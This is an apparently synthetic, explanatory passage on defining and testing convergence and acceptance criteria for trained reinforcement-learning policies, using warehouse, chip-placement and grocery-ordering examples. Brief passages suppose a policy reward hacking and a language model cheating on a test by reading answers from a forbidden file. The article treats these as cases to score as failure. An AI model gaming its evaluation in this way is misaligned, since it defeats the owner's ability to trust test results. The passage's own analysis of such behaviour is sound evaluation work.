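# Defining convergence criteria for a trained reinforcement-learning policy

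## What it means for a trained policy to have converged

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. Training has no natural end, so engineers usually stop when the score no longer rises and then describe the program as converged. Mathematicians say a sequence converges when it approaches a fixed limit, but in reinforcement learning the word covers several claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

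### The basic terms in one task

For example, a small robot cart might carry parcels to a packing desk across a warehouse floor of 25 squares, five by five. At every move, it observes which square it is on and goes one square up, down, left or right. It loses one point for each move and gains 20 for reaching the desk. These points are the reward. The policy is the rule that maps what the cart observes to what it does. Here it can be a table with 25 entries, one for each square, but a cart that sees through a camera needs a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers.

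One delivery is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. A cart that starts six squares from the desk and takes a shortest route gets a return of 20 − 6 = 14, while one that takes 15 moves gets 5. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward i moves ahead by γ^i, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Each episode begins in a starting state, and the starting-state distribution gives how often each one occurs. For example, 70% of parcels might come from a near shelf and 30% from a far one. Chance affects the starting state, the environment and often the policy, so a single delivery is weak evidence of the policy's quality. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard measure of quality, the expected return over episodes whose starting states come from the starting-state distribution.

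A training run is one complete execution of the training procedure with one random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in a run. A run of a million moves that saves a checkpoint every 50,000 moves produces 20 different policies, and someone has to choose which one to use.

### Where convergence is a theorem

If the designer knows exactly how the warehouse responds to every move, no trial and error is necessary. A procedure called value iteration computes the value of each square, meaning the best discounted return that any policy could collect from there. It starts from an arbitrary guess, such as zero everywhere, and then sweeps repeatedly over all the squares with this update:

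```
V_new(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s' | s, a) · V_old(s') ]
```

r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and p(s' | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s'. If the largest error in V_old is e, the bracket is off by at most γ·e for every action, because the rewards are exact and the probabilities add up to one. Taking the maximum over actions doesn't increase this bound, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less. The bound falls below 1% of the initial error after 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and after 459 sweeps at γ = 0.99.

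The argument also gives a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the true values. The remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the last sweep. At γ = 0.9 that multiplier is nine, so if no value changed by more than 0.01 in the last sweep, every value is within 0.09 of the true one. In this setting, a small enough change in the last sweep proves that the values are close to correct. People make the same inference from a flat learning curve, but the proof depends on the error shrinking by a guaranteed factor with each sweep.

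### What neural-network training loses

Three ingredients of modern reinforcement learning remove that factor, on the account that Echevarrieta and colleagues give of earlier research.

One is function approximation. Each adjustable number in a network affects the estimates for many situations, so a correction in one corner of the warehouse shifts the estimates in another. With a table, correcting the entry for one square doesn't change the other 24.

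The training data also come from the policy being trained. The cart learns about the squares it visits, and each update changes which squares it visits, so the next update uses a different sample. Successive observations also resemble one another, and designers add random moves so that the cart explores.

Bootstrapping means updating estimates from other estimates. It is harmless in value iteration because each sweep shrinks the old errors and adds no new ones. But a network adds a fitting error at every update, and bootstrapping passes that error on to neighbouring states, where it can feed back and grow.

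The return can fall and recover during a single run. Some algorithms limit how far one update may move the policy, and a few of these have proofs of steady improvement. The proofs assume conditions such as accurate value estimates, and Echevarrieta and colleagues observe that these conditions rarely hold in practice. Outside small environments with known dynamics, one can only estimate a policy's expected return from a finite number of episodes. A small difference between two such estimates does not limit how far the policy may be from the best one, and training can stall far from it.

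### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls a policy converged may be asserting any of the following:

1. The score is flat: the measured return no longer improves by an amount that matters.
2. The behaviour has stopped changing: successive checkpoints do the same things in the same situations.
3. The behaviour holds in other conditions, such as unfamiliar starting states or a changed environment.
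4. The score tracks the target objective, which is whatever the owner of the system wants.

In the warehouse example, each can occur without the others. Suppose several six-move routes lead from the shelf to the desk, and one crosses a ramp where parcels fall off and break. The owner wants intact parcels, but the reward counts only moves and arrivals, not breakage.

If the network switches between the ramp and a smooth route from one checkpoint to the next, every checkpoint still returns 14, because both routes take six moves. The learning curve is flat even though the behaviour keeps changing. Breakages rise and fall without affecting the score, and a cart that has not been trained on detours would get stuck if a pallet were left in the wrong aisle.

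Behaviour can also freeze while the score moves. Many training schedules reduce the size of the updates to zero by the end, which fixes the policy whatever it has learned. If parcels then begin to arrive from farther shelves, the measured return drops week by week although the cart does exactly what it did before in every square. (While conditions stay the same, a frozen policy does have a constant expected return. That is the only one of the four claims that implies another, and the implication does not run backwards.)

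An early checkpoint still takes the long route along the outer wall, in ten moves, and reaches the desk whichever inner aisle is blocked. Its return of 10 will rise further, its route will change, and the reward still does not depend on breakage.

Finally, if the owner subtracts 30 points for each broken parcel, the score agrees with what the owner wants from the first random checkpoint onward, even while the cart moves erratically and differently in every episode and nothing has levelled off. That agreement may break later if the policy learns to earn points in a way the owner did not foresee, which is known as reward hacking.

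### How often researchers show convergence

The best count of how researchers handle the question comes from cybersecurity, where they train policies to defend networks, find software flaws or disguise malware. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of security survey), McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) looked for 11 methodological faults in papers from 2018 to 2025. They began with 1,603 papers, kept the 363 that appeared in a highly ranked venue or drew more than ten citations a year, and narrowed those to 66 whose main contribution was to apply reinforcement learning with neural networks to a security problem. Two reviewers independently graded each fault in each paper as present, partly present or not present. They agreed on 81.5% of the gradings, with a Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, of 0.712. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose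 the milder grade where the evidence stayed ambiguous.

The most common fault was failing to fully demonstrate that the policy had converged before training stopped. Of 66 papers, the reviewers found no demonstration in 28, a partial one in 19, and a full one in 19, so 47 papers (71.2%) fell short. If the partial cases are excluded, a different fault was more common. In 38 papers, the reviewers found no sign that more than one policy had been trained, so it is unclear how much those results owed to luck. Some policies may have converged even where this was not demonstrated, since the figures reflect only what was reported, in influential papers from one field.

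The reviewers, McFadden and colleagues, define a converged policy as one that has reached a stable strategy, even a sub-optimal one. This definition is about behaviour, but the evidence they recommend mostly shows that the score is flat. They ask for a plot of episode rewards, or of some task-specific measure, that stabilises before training ends, together with its variation across runs. Since they call determining convergence a difficult and open problem, this may be as much as one can ask of a published paper, but papers that met this standard would still leave three of the four claims largely open.

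The reviewers illustrate the plot with MiniCAGE, a simulated company network of 13 machines in which the trained policy must keep an attacker away from a critical server. They trained with four versions of PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits the size of each policy update. One version used the default settings of a standard software library, and the other three each changed one setting (the learning rate, the discount factor, or the clipping value that enforces PPO's limit). They ran each version 20 times for 2.5 million steps and plotted the mean reward with a 95% confidence interval.

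The default version and the one with altered clipping had more or less levelled off between 2.0 and 2.5 million steps, with little variation between runs. The versions with an altered learning rate and an altered discount factor were still improving at 2.5 million steps and varied more. Ranking the four at that point would compare two policies that had levelled off with two that were still improving, and a plot of only the end points would not show this. The comparison also needed repeated runs, because at 500,000 steps the upper edge of the interval for the altered learning rate looked like the second-best result on the chart, while the mean of the 20 runs was clearly lower. The reviewers judged all this by eye and set no slope or interval width at which a curve counts as level, so another reader could judge convergence differently.

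### A dispute over criteria that nobody fixed in advance

In chip design, a disagreement of this kind has lasted for years over macro placement, the step where designers decide where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays. In 2021, a Google team reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could, in under six hours, produce layouts that matched or surpassed those of human experts. The team later released the method as Circuit Training and renamed it AlphaChip.

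The policy places blocks one at a time on a grid. When the last one is down, the program computes a proxy cost, and the reward is the negative of that number:

```
proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 · density + 0.5 · congestion
```

Google engineers recommended these weights to outside researchers. A chip company wants a finished chip that is small, runs fast and draws little power. Commercial design software measures those properties only after it has placed the remaining components and routed the wires, so the proxy cost serves as a stand-in that takes less computation.

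*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) re-ran the method on three openly available processor designs in two manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones, reached the lowest proxy cost in four of the six cases. Human experts did better on the larger designs in the final chip measurements.

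The group also questioned how well proxy cost predicts the final measurements. It took 15 layouts of one design with a proxy cost below 0.9 and ranked them by proxy cost and by each final measurement. It compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is +1 when two rankings order every pair of items the same way and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The correlation with proxy cost was 0.257 for routed wire length, 0.048 for power and −0.010 for area. A value of 0.257 means that the two rankings agreed on about 63% of pairs. With 15 layouts the standard error is about 0.19, so even the correlation for wire length is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

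Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied to the 2023 results in November 2024, after Igor Markov's critical meta-analysis, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), had given those results a wider audience. Their paper, *That Chip Has Sailed*, objected that the re-run skipped pre-training (practice on other chips before the test), used 26 parallel data-collecting processes where the *Nature* work used 512, tested on outdated manufacturing technology, and did not train to convergence.

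For the last point, they took convergence to mean that the training loss, the quantity the optimiser reduces, falls and then levels off. They checked the loss curves on the critics' project site, which covered four of the six cases. Training in those four stopped at between 160,000 and 350,000 steps. The loss was still falling at the end in two cases, and had jumped at around 100,000 and 130,000 steps in the other two.

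One of the remaining cases had run for a million steps, and the critics' published plot of it looked flat. Goldie and colleagues rejected the plot because it showed only the components of the score, which are wirelength, density and congestion. They wanted the total loss, which also includes the error of the network's value estimates and several penalty terms that keep training stable. Compared with the score components, the total loss is a better indicator of whether the network is still changing but a worse indicator of layout quality. The error of the value estimates can rise simply because the policy has begun to produce layouts unlike its earlier ones, including better ones. The complaint looks fair for the four short runs, at least as a reason to train longer. For the million-step run, it amounts to a different definition of convergence, and there was no earlier agreement on which definition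 applied.

Both sides accepted the same numbers on the proxy. Goldie and colleagues called the correlation weak but positive and considered that normal, since developers also train language models on a noisy proxy for what they want, predicting the next word. They objected that the test covered a single design in an old technology, and that the cut-off at 0.9 excluded most of the critics' results. A narrow range of scores does tend to lower a correlation. But a trained policy produces its layouts in that low range, and anyone choosing among finished layouts needs the proxy to work there. Neither side had said beforehand how strong a correlation would be enough.

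Google defends AlphaChip with evidence about the target objective itself. It reports that successive generations of its AI processors used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts. It also describes a blind comparison from 2020 in which engineers judged layouts of 20 blocks by final quality. They preferred AlphaChip's layouts to those of one commercial tool by 15 to 1, with four ties, and to those of another by 13 to 4, with three ties. This is the right kind of evidence for the claim that optimizing the score leads to good chips, but outsiders cannot check it because the designs are proprietary and the tool vendors' licences forbid public comparisons.

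The critics have since responded with a larger study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), whose revised version passed peer review in December 2025. They doubled the training from the 200 iterations that Google's documentation suggests to 400, raised the number of data-collecting processes to 256, added designs in 7-nanometre technology, and tested the pre-trained network that Google had released in August 2024. Simulated annealing now had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine cases, and the pre-trained network in two. Their table of criticisms lists no remaining gap for training to convergence.

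That verdict is a little generous. Doubling the training answers the complaint about length, but the study still reports the best proxy cost found at any iteration and sets no test for the total loss, so the disagreement over which curve should be used to judge convergence remains. The choice is defensible because the product is a layout, and a company can use the best one from a run whatever the policy does afterwards.

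In the new results, two runs on one design used the same machine, software, input and random seed, yet the loss fell as it should in one and never came down in the other. A single failed run therefore proves little, and a failure was recorded only after at least two more runs. On the largest 7-nanometre design, with 532 blocks, training from scratch was abandoned after three attempts in which both the loss and the score stayed flat. The outcome was recorded as divergence, although the levelling-off test alone would have passed all three runs. On the same design, Google's pre-trained network reached a proxy cost of 0.707, and simulated annealing reached 0.693.

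Cheng and colleagues also repeated the proxy test with 30 layouts of a 7-nanometre design. The correlation rose to 0.402 for wire length and 0.320 for power, but stayed at 0.05 to 0.09 for the two measures of timing. With a standard error near 0.13, the links to wire length and power are probably real, but there is no evidence of a link to timing. They also compared the pre-trained network's layout of a four-core processor in the same technology with one by human experts. The network's layout had a proxy cost, the score that training optimises, of 0.908, against 1.186 for the human one (lower is better). After routing, however, the network's layout had 8.9 metres of wire, against 6.5 for the human one, and its total timing shortfall was about four times as large. This shortfall is the sum of the delays by which signals arrive late.

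## Writing the criteria and sizing the tests before training

The chip-placement dispute was hard to settle because each side could choose its definition of convergence, and its standard for the proxy, after the results were known. To prevent this, the owner of the policy writes an acceptance criterion before training, in enough detail that two people with the same data would reach the same verdict.

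### The parts of a criterion

The simplest criterion is a measure and a threshold. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) use language models to write the training set-up for robots, and count the result as a success if the trained policy's performance J meets a task-specific threshold τ (J ≥ τ). This is the right core, but an evaluator can only estimate J, and the inequality doesn't specify which episodes to run, how many, or what to do when the average is just above τ.

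A full criterion has seven parts:

- **Quantity:** what the evaluator records in each episode, such as return, or success or failure.
- **Population:** the situations to which the claim applies, and how often each occurs.
- **Summary statistic:** how the evaluator combines the episodes. A mean can hide a few disastrous episodes that a lower-tail mean, the average over the worst 5%, would expose.
- **Threshold:** the value that the policy must reach.
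- **Confidence level:** how strong the evidence must be. At 95%, a policy that really falls short passes at most 5% of the time.
- **Sample size:** the number of episodes and of training runs.
- **Consequence of failure:** what the owner will do if the policy fails, such as train longer or keep the incumbent.

People often skip the last part. Without it, a failed test tends to start a negotiation about whether the test mattered.

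The quantity also needs a denominator. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) recommend settling the criteria before choosing where to test or who will judge. They point out that a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as 90% on the first attempt. A criterion for a robot should therefore fix the time limit and the treatment of retries, aborted attempts and human help. Energy per attempt likewise differs from energy per successful completion, because the second includes the energy spent on failures.

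### An invented example

In this invented example, a grocery chain with 120 stores wants to train a policy that orders stock. Every night, the policy observes the stock on the shelves, goods in transit, recent sales, planned promotions and the weather forecast, and decides how many cases of each product to send to each store. The chain trains it in a simulator built from past sales. An episode covers one store over a 91-day quarter, and its starting state is the stock and pending deliveries on the first morning. The incumbent is a simple rule that tops up each product to a fixed level.

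The proxy reward for one simulated day is:

```
reward = margin on goods sold − holding cost − stock-out cost
```

The target objective is quarterly profit per store. The proxy can diverge from it because the cost of a stock-out is only an estimate, since nobody records the customers who went elsewhere, and because the proxy omits the wages of the staff who unpack deliveries. A policy that orders many small deliveries might raise the proxy and lower the profit.

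### Where the thresholds come from

In the simulator, the incumbent earns a mean reward of £4,000 per store per day. A random policy, which orders any permitted quantity with equal probability, earns £2,500. Comparing the two shows how much the ordering decisions affect the reward. If the random policy had earned £3,950, almost any policy would have looked good, and the chain would have needed to fix the simulator before training anything. This check is less common than it should be. In their review of 66 security papers, McFadden and colleagues found 15 that did not clearly show that the trained policy improved on what the environment already delivered, and 18 that showed it only in part.

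The owner has to decide by how much the new policy must beat the incumbent. The new system would cost £30 per store per day to run, so a smaller gain would lose money. The managers also decide that £80, or 2% of the incumbent's reward, is the smallest gain that would justify the disruption. A policy passes when the lower confidence limit on its gain exceeds a threshold, which they set at £30. They use £80 to plan the size of the test, which must be large enough that a policy with a true gain of £80 nearly always passes. They shouldn't use £80 as the threshold, because a policy with a true gain of exactly £80 would then fail 95% of the time.

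For rare disasters, the threshold can be derived from the cost of a failure. The chain defines a severe shortage as a full day on which a store lacks more than a quarter of its everyday products. It estimates the damage at £50,000 per shortage, mostly from customers who never return, a loss that the proxy's stock-out cost does not cover. If the chain accepts an expected loss of at most £500 per store per quarter from severe shortages, it can tolerate them in at most 500/50,000, or 1%, of store-quarters.

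The table shows the chain's criteria. All limits are one-sided at 95% confidence, and all amounts except profit are per store per day. The chain keeps two sets of situations out of training: a validation set for choosing between checkpoints and a final test set that it uses once, on the chosen checkpoint.

| Criterion | Quantity | Situations | Pass mark | Sample | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
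| Levelling off | Rise in mean reward over the last fifth of training | Validation set | Upper limit below £20 | 10 training runs | Extend training by half, once |
| Gain | Mean reward minus the incumbent's | Final test set | Lower limit above £30 | 900 store-quarters | Keep the incumbent |
| Repeatability | Share of training runs whose policy gains more than £30 | Fresh simulated quarters | Lower limit above 70% | 10 training runs, all successful | Find the cause before retraining |
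| Poor quarters | Mean of the worst 5% of store-quarters minus the incumbent's worst 5% | Final test set | Lower limit above −£200 | 900 store-quarters (the worst 45) | Keep the incumbent |
| Severe shortages | Share of store-quarters with a severe shortage | Final test set | Upper limit below 1% | 900 store-quarters, at most 3 with a shortage | Keep the incumbent |
| Changed conditions | Gain over the incumbent under the same change | Deliveries two days late; demand 20% higher or lower; a day's sales data missing | Lower limit above £0 for every change | 900 store-quarters per change | Retrain with that change included |
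| Profit | Quarterly profit per store, after running costs, minus that of stores on the incumbent | Live trial | Lower limit above £0 | 60 stores with the policy and 60 without, for one quarter | Withdraw the policy and revise the reward |

The criterion for levelling off uses an upper limit because it has to show that any remaining improvement is small. Noise raises that limit and makes the criterion harder to meet, so the chain has to collect enough data to rule out a rise of £20. A common shortcut is to call the curve flat when a test finds no statistically significant improvement, but a small or noisy test will nearly always produce that result, even while the policy is improving quickly.

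### Requiring every criterion or adding up a score

The chain could require the policy to pass every row, or it could combine the rows into a weighted score. The case for a weighted score is that the owner does trade profit against the risk of shortages. A policy that adds £200 a day but causes severe shortages in 2% of store-quarters gains £18,200 a quarter for an expected loss of £1,000, so rejecting it seems foolish.

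That argument works only if the prices are right. The £50,000 is a guess about customers who leave, and if the true figure were £1 million, the same policy would lose money. The proxy reward is also a weighted score, and training has pushed the policy towards whatever its weights undervalue. Grading the result with another set of guessed weights offers little protection. Gao and colleagues also conclude that no single score captures the trade-offs among methods. They cite studies in which making a robot's model smaller or faster left the success rate unchanged but worsened the motion or raised the overall cost. An owner who looked only at success, or gave it most of the weight, would have missed these problems.

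A sensible compromise is to require policies to pass every criterion, then rank those that pass by a weighted score. The chain can still loosen a limit it finds too strict, but it has to do so openly and before the test.

When a policy must pass every test to be accepted, and each test has a false-pass rate of at most 5%, the overall false-pass rate is also at most 5%, however many criteria there are and whether or not the tests are independent. A policy that should be rejected fails to meet at least one criterion, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that criterion. Its chance of passing all the tests cannot be higher than its chance of passing that one.

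Requiring a policy to pass every test increases the chance that a good policy is rejected. If a good policy passes each of five independent tests with probability 0.9, it passes all five only 59% of the time. Tests that share episodes are not independent, and the probability of passing all five can then be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Dropping any criterion whose failure would change nothing and making the remaining tests larger reduces this problem. If a good policy passes each of five independent tests with probability 0.98, it passes all five about 90% of the time.

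### How many episodes

Robot researchers often judge a policy on very few trials, because a person has to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range at about 10 to 60. If a policy succeeds in ten out of ten trials, the textbook confidence interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true success rate is known exactly. This happens because the width is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the observed success rate, here 1.

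The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true success rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. For n trials and z = 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence, it is:

```
[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)
```

With p = 1, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 10 successes in 10, this gives 10/13.84, so the interval runs from 0.72 to 1.00, which is compatible with a policy that fails more than one time in four. Fifty successes in 50 would raise the lower end to 0.93.

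Testing for rare failures takes more episodes. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is 0.99^n. This first drops below 5% at n = 299, so it takes 299 episodes without a failure to claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. But a policy with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would pass this test only 74% of the time. The grocery chain therefore uses 900 store-quarters and allows up to three severe shortages. A policy with a true rate of 1% would pass that test about 2% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass about 99% of the time.

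Comparing two policies takes still more trials, because both results are uncertain. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success rates and m their average. To detect the difference with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each policy needs about this many trials:

```
n = [ 1.96 · √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

For 60% against 70%, n is about 356. For 60% against 65%, it is about 1,470, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

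Snyder and colleagues tested the robot policy Octo on putting a carrot on a plate, 100 times with a 20% chance of distracting objects in the scene and 100 times with a 40% chance. Octo succeeded 68% and 59% of the time, respectively. They found no statistically significant difference with any of their tests. They calculated that, if those were the true success rates, reliably detecting the difference would require allowing up to 500 trials per condition. They added that the distractors may well hurt performance and that the test was too small to show it.

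The grocery chain has an easier task because it can run both policies on the same simulated customers and record the difference in reward. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of £400, and the chain wants a 98% chance of passing a policy with a true gain of £80 against a threshold of £30. It needs ((1.645 + 2.054) · 400/50)² store-quarters, or about 876, which it rounds up to 900. Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-pass rate, 2.054 corresponds to the 98% chance of passing, and 50 is the difference between £80 and £30.

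### Why more episodes cannot replace more training runs

All those episodes measure one trained policy. If the chain repeats the training with a different random seed, it will get a different policy with a different true gain. Let the standard deviation between training runs be σ_run and the standard deviation between episodes be σ_ep. With R runs and n episodes for each, the variance of the overall average is:

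```
σ_run²/R + σ_ep²/(R · n)
```

Raising n shrinks only the second term. Suppose σ_run is £60 and σ_ep is £400. One run with 900 episodes gives a standard error of about £61, and a hundred times as many episodes would reduce it only to about £60. Ten runs with 90 episodes each, the same 900 in total, would reduce it to about £23.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the chain planned to deploy one saved policy and never retrain, the other runs would be irrelevant and many episodes on that policy would be the right evidence. But it plans to retrain every quarter as tastes and prices change, so it also needs to know that the training procedure works reliably. Comparing two training methods requires repeated runs for the same reason.

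McFadden and colleagues found no agreed number of runs. They recommend at least five and encourage 20 or 50 for stronger claims. If all R runs succeed, the 95% lower limit on the procedure's success rate is 0.05^(1/R), which is 55% for five runs, 74% for ten, 86% for 20 and 94% for 50. Ten successful runs would therefore narrowly clear the grocery chain's pass mark of 70%, but a single failure would put the limit below it. Even a procedure that works 98% of the time would succeed in all ten runs only 82% of the time. The chain accepts this because each run is expensive, but it is the weakest part of the plan.

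An experiment by McFadden and colleagues shows how much results can vary between training runs. They trained a policy to look for a common type of flaw in websites, 20 times with the original description of the situation and 20 times with a more detailed one. On average, the policies found 75.2% of the flaws with the original description (95% interval 59.4% to 90.9%) and 85.3% with the detailed one (76.7% to 94.0%). If these are ordinary intervals for a mean, single runs with the original description had a standard deviation of around 35 percentage points. McFadden and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the 10-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 9 points, so 20 runs for each version were too few to establish it.

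### Stopping a test early

A fixed sample size wastes trials when the answer is obvious early. If a new policy succeeds in all of its first 20 trials and the incumbent fails in all of its own, there is little reason to run another 336 of each. A tempting shortcut is to run the usual test after every few trials and stop when the result is significant.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first pass raises the false-positive rate. Each look at the data is another chance to pass by luck, and stopping there rules out later trials that might reverse the result. For a normally distributed measure with no true difference, testing at the 5% level produces a false positive about 14% of the time with five equally spaced looks and about 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is eventually certain. Adding a few more trials after a disappointing result has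 the same effect on a smaller scale.

Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results repeatedly by setting a stricter standard at each check. STEP, which Snyder and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for success-or-failure outcomes. Before the first trial, the evaluator fixes the error rate and the maximum number of trials. For every possible pair of success counts for the two policies, a program computes how likely that pair would be if the policies were equally good, checking a range of shared success rates. It then marks as many pairs as possible as stopping points while keeping the total chance of a false stop within the error rate. The allowed chance of a false stop grows by the same amount with each trial, which is 0.01 percentage points for a 5% error rate and a maximum of 500 trials. The program does all this in advance, so during the test the evaluator only has to look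 up the current counts.

In simulations with a maximum of 500 trials, STEP kept to the 5% rate. Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, exceeded it when applied after every trial. On a real robot that folds towels, Snyder and colleagues compared two checkpoints from one training run, saved after 10,000 and 80,000 steps. They succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each checkpoint with the maximum set at 50, and after 23 with the maximum set at 500, so the larger maximum would have added only four trials per checkpoint. The result applies to one training run and shouldn't be generalized much beyond the five starting arrangements tested, each of which was used ten times.

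The largest saving came from a simulated comparison of two policies, in which the new policy had to be better on all three tasks. A fixed design would have taken 1,500 trials per policy. STEP needed 392, while two older sequential methods needed 554 and 578, a saving of 32% over the slower one. Most of the advantage came from one task in which both policies nearly always failed. On another task, one of the older methods was slightly faster. Snyder and colleagues ran each of the three tests at a 1% error rate to keep the total at 3%. Because the new policy had to win on every task, running each test at 3% would have given the same guarantee and probably finished sooner.

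Success or failure is a crude measure. A robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both score zero. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to any score with known lower and upper bounds, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a bet. The evaluator starts with £1 and, before each trial, stakes a fraction ξ on the new policy. The capital then changes by this factor:

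```
1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score)
```

If the new policy is no better than the old one, the capital does not grow on average, however the evaluator chooses the stakes. The chance that it ever reaches £20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can look after every trial, stop as soon as the capital reaches £20, and declare the new policy better at the 5% level. If the new policy scores 0.8 and the old one 0.5 every time, a stake of 0.5 multiplies the capital by 1.15 per trial, and it passes £20 at trial 22. (The guarantee limits how often a policy that is no better will pass. It does not mean that a policy that has passed is better with 95% probability, although the main theorem in the paper is worded that way round.)

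Snyder and colleagues applied this to recorded trials from an earlier robotics study. On five simulated tasks, a fixed design took 2,000 trials in total, STEP on success or failure took 1,280, and N-SCORE on partial credit took 598, 70% fewer than the fixed design. On five hardware tasks, the totals were 500, 376 and 286. N-SCORE's advantage over STEP came from the finer score, since N-SCORE needed more trials than STEP when both used only success or failure, and an older general-purpose method did about as well as N-SCORE with partial credit.

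Partial credit also changes the claim, because a policy can complete more steps on average and still finish the whole task less often. An owner who needs finished tasks therefore cannot substitute the faster partial-credit test for the one in the criterion.

N-SCORE also works on ordinary reinforcement-learning returns. Snyder and colleagues used it to compare policies trained with PPO and with DDPG, another common algorithm, on seven simulated control tasks. The test needed 894 of a possible 14,000 episodes, and more than half of those went to a single task in which the two policies had similar but erratic scores. The need for bounds is awkward for the grocery chain because daily reward has no natural maximum. If the chain sets very wide bounds to be safe, every difference shrinks on the rescaled score and the test needs more episodes.

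The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidates. Ten policies make 45 pairs, and the traditional correction divides the allowed error rate equally among them, so a total of 5% leaves 0.11% for each pair. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) passes the error allowance of each decided pair on to the undecided ones and runs more trials of the policies that need them. The evaluator must fix the plan for passing on the allowance before collecting any data. Information from a simulator can shape the plan. If that information is wrong, the test may take longer, but the error rate still holds.

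In the best case, on recorded hardware trials of four robot policies, AnyRank reached a complete ranking with about half the trials that equal division required. In tests on synthetic data with five to 20 policies, the saving ranged from under 1% to 37%, though AnyRank sometimes settled more pairs as well. Even after 5,106 trials of seven policies, it could identify the two worst but could not separate the top five, whose average scores ran from 0.403 to 0.459. A popular alternative, which ranks policies from pairwise preferences much as chess ratings do, produced a complete order from the same data, but this order differed from the complete one it had produced after 2,450 trials.

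All three methods assume that the trials are independent and come from the population named in the criterion. For the grocery chain, a fixed sample of 900 is simpler because simulating a quarter takes little compute. Sequential tests are most useful where each trial takes a person's time or puts equipment at risk.

### How to score cheating

A policy can pass a test by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the simulator or, if it is a language model, by reading the answer from a file it was not supposed to open. Suppose that in 100 attempts a policy succeeds legitimately in 50, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Running more trials won't narrow this range, because it comes from how the evaluator counts cheating.

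The choice matters even more when the evaluator reads the result off a fitted curve. Suppose the evaluator measures the task length at which a language model succeeds half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The longest tasks in the test take 16 hours, and on those the model has the same record as above: 50% honest successes, 20% cheating and 30% failures. If honest success falls by ten percentage points each time the task length doubles, and the share of cheating stays the same, the estimate is 16 hours when cheating counts as failure, 32 hours when the evaluator discards those attempts, and 64 hours when cheating counts as success. The last two estimates are longer than any task in the test, so they depend entirely on extending the curve.

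A company that set a 24-hour limit on this measure but left the scoring rule for later could justify either passing or failing the policy. Counting cheating as failure is usually the right default for an acceptance test, because the owner wants the task done as intended. Discarding those attempts can bias the result, because it removes the tasks on which the policy was most likely to cheat, and those may also be the hardest. The grocery chain gives any store-quarter in which the policy exploits a simulator error the same score as the random policy, keeps it in the denominator, and reports the number of such store-quarters separately.

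### Amending a criterion

A reasonable objection is that thresholds written before training are guesses. The chain does not yet know how noisy its simulator is, how a late delivery affects a store, or whether £80 a day is achievable, so it may seem odd to commit to numbers it chose when it knew least.

The chain can still change the numbers, but it needs to keep a dated record of each change, with the old and new values, the reason, and which results anyone had seen by then. Suppose that in the third week a pilot on the validation set shows that the differences in reward have a standard deviation of £550, not £400. The required sample rises from 876 to about 1,656 store-quarters. The chain records the amendment and enlarges the final test set, which nobody has opened. This improves the test without favouring either outcome.

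It would be different if the final test gave a lower limit of £26 and a manager then argued that running costs could fall to £25. The manager may be right, and the chain may be right to deploy the policy, but the record should show that the policy failed the £30 criterion, who accepted it anyway, and why. To claim that the policy meets the new threshold at 95% confidence, the chain has to test it again on situations that played no part in the decision.

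## Building the evaluation system alongside training

The grocery chain's criteria call for testing the policy on 900 store-quarters in situations it has never met, and for judging ten training runs in the same way. This requires a second program, the evaluator, because the training program's reward curve comes from the situations the policy is learning on, usually with exploratory random actions mixed in. Echevarrieta and colleagues cite earlier work in which such curves were optimistic compared with separate validation episodes. The chain has to build the evaluator before training starts, because nobody can later test a checkpoint that the trainer never saved.

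### The parts, in building order

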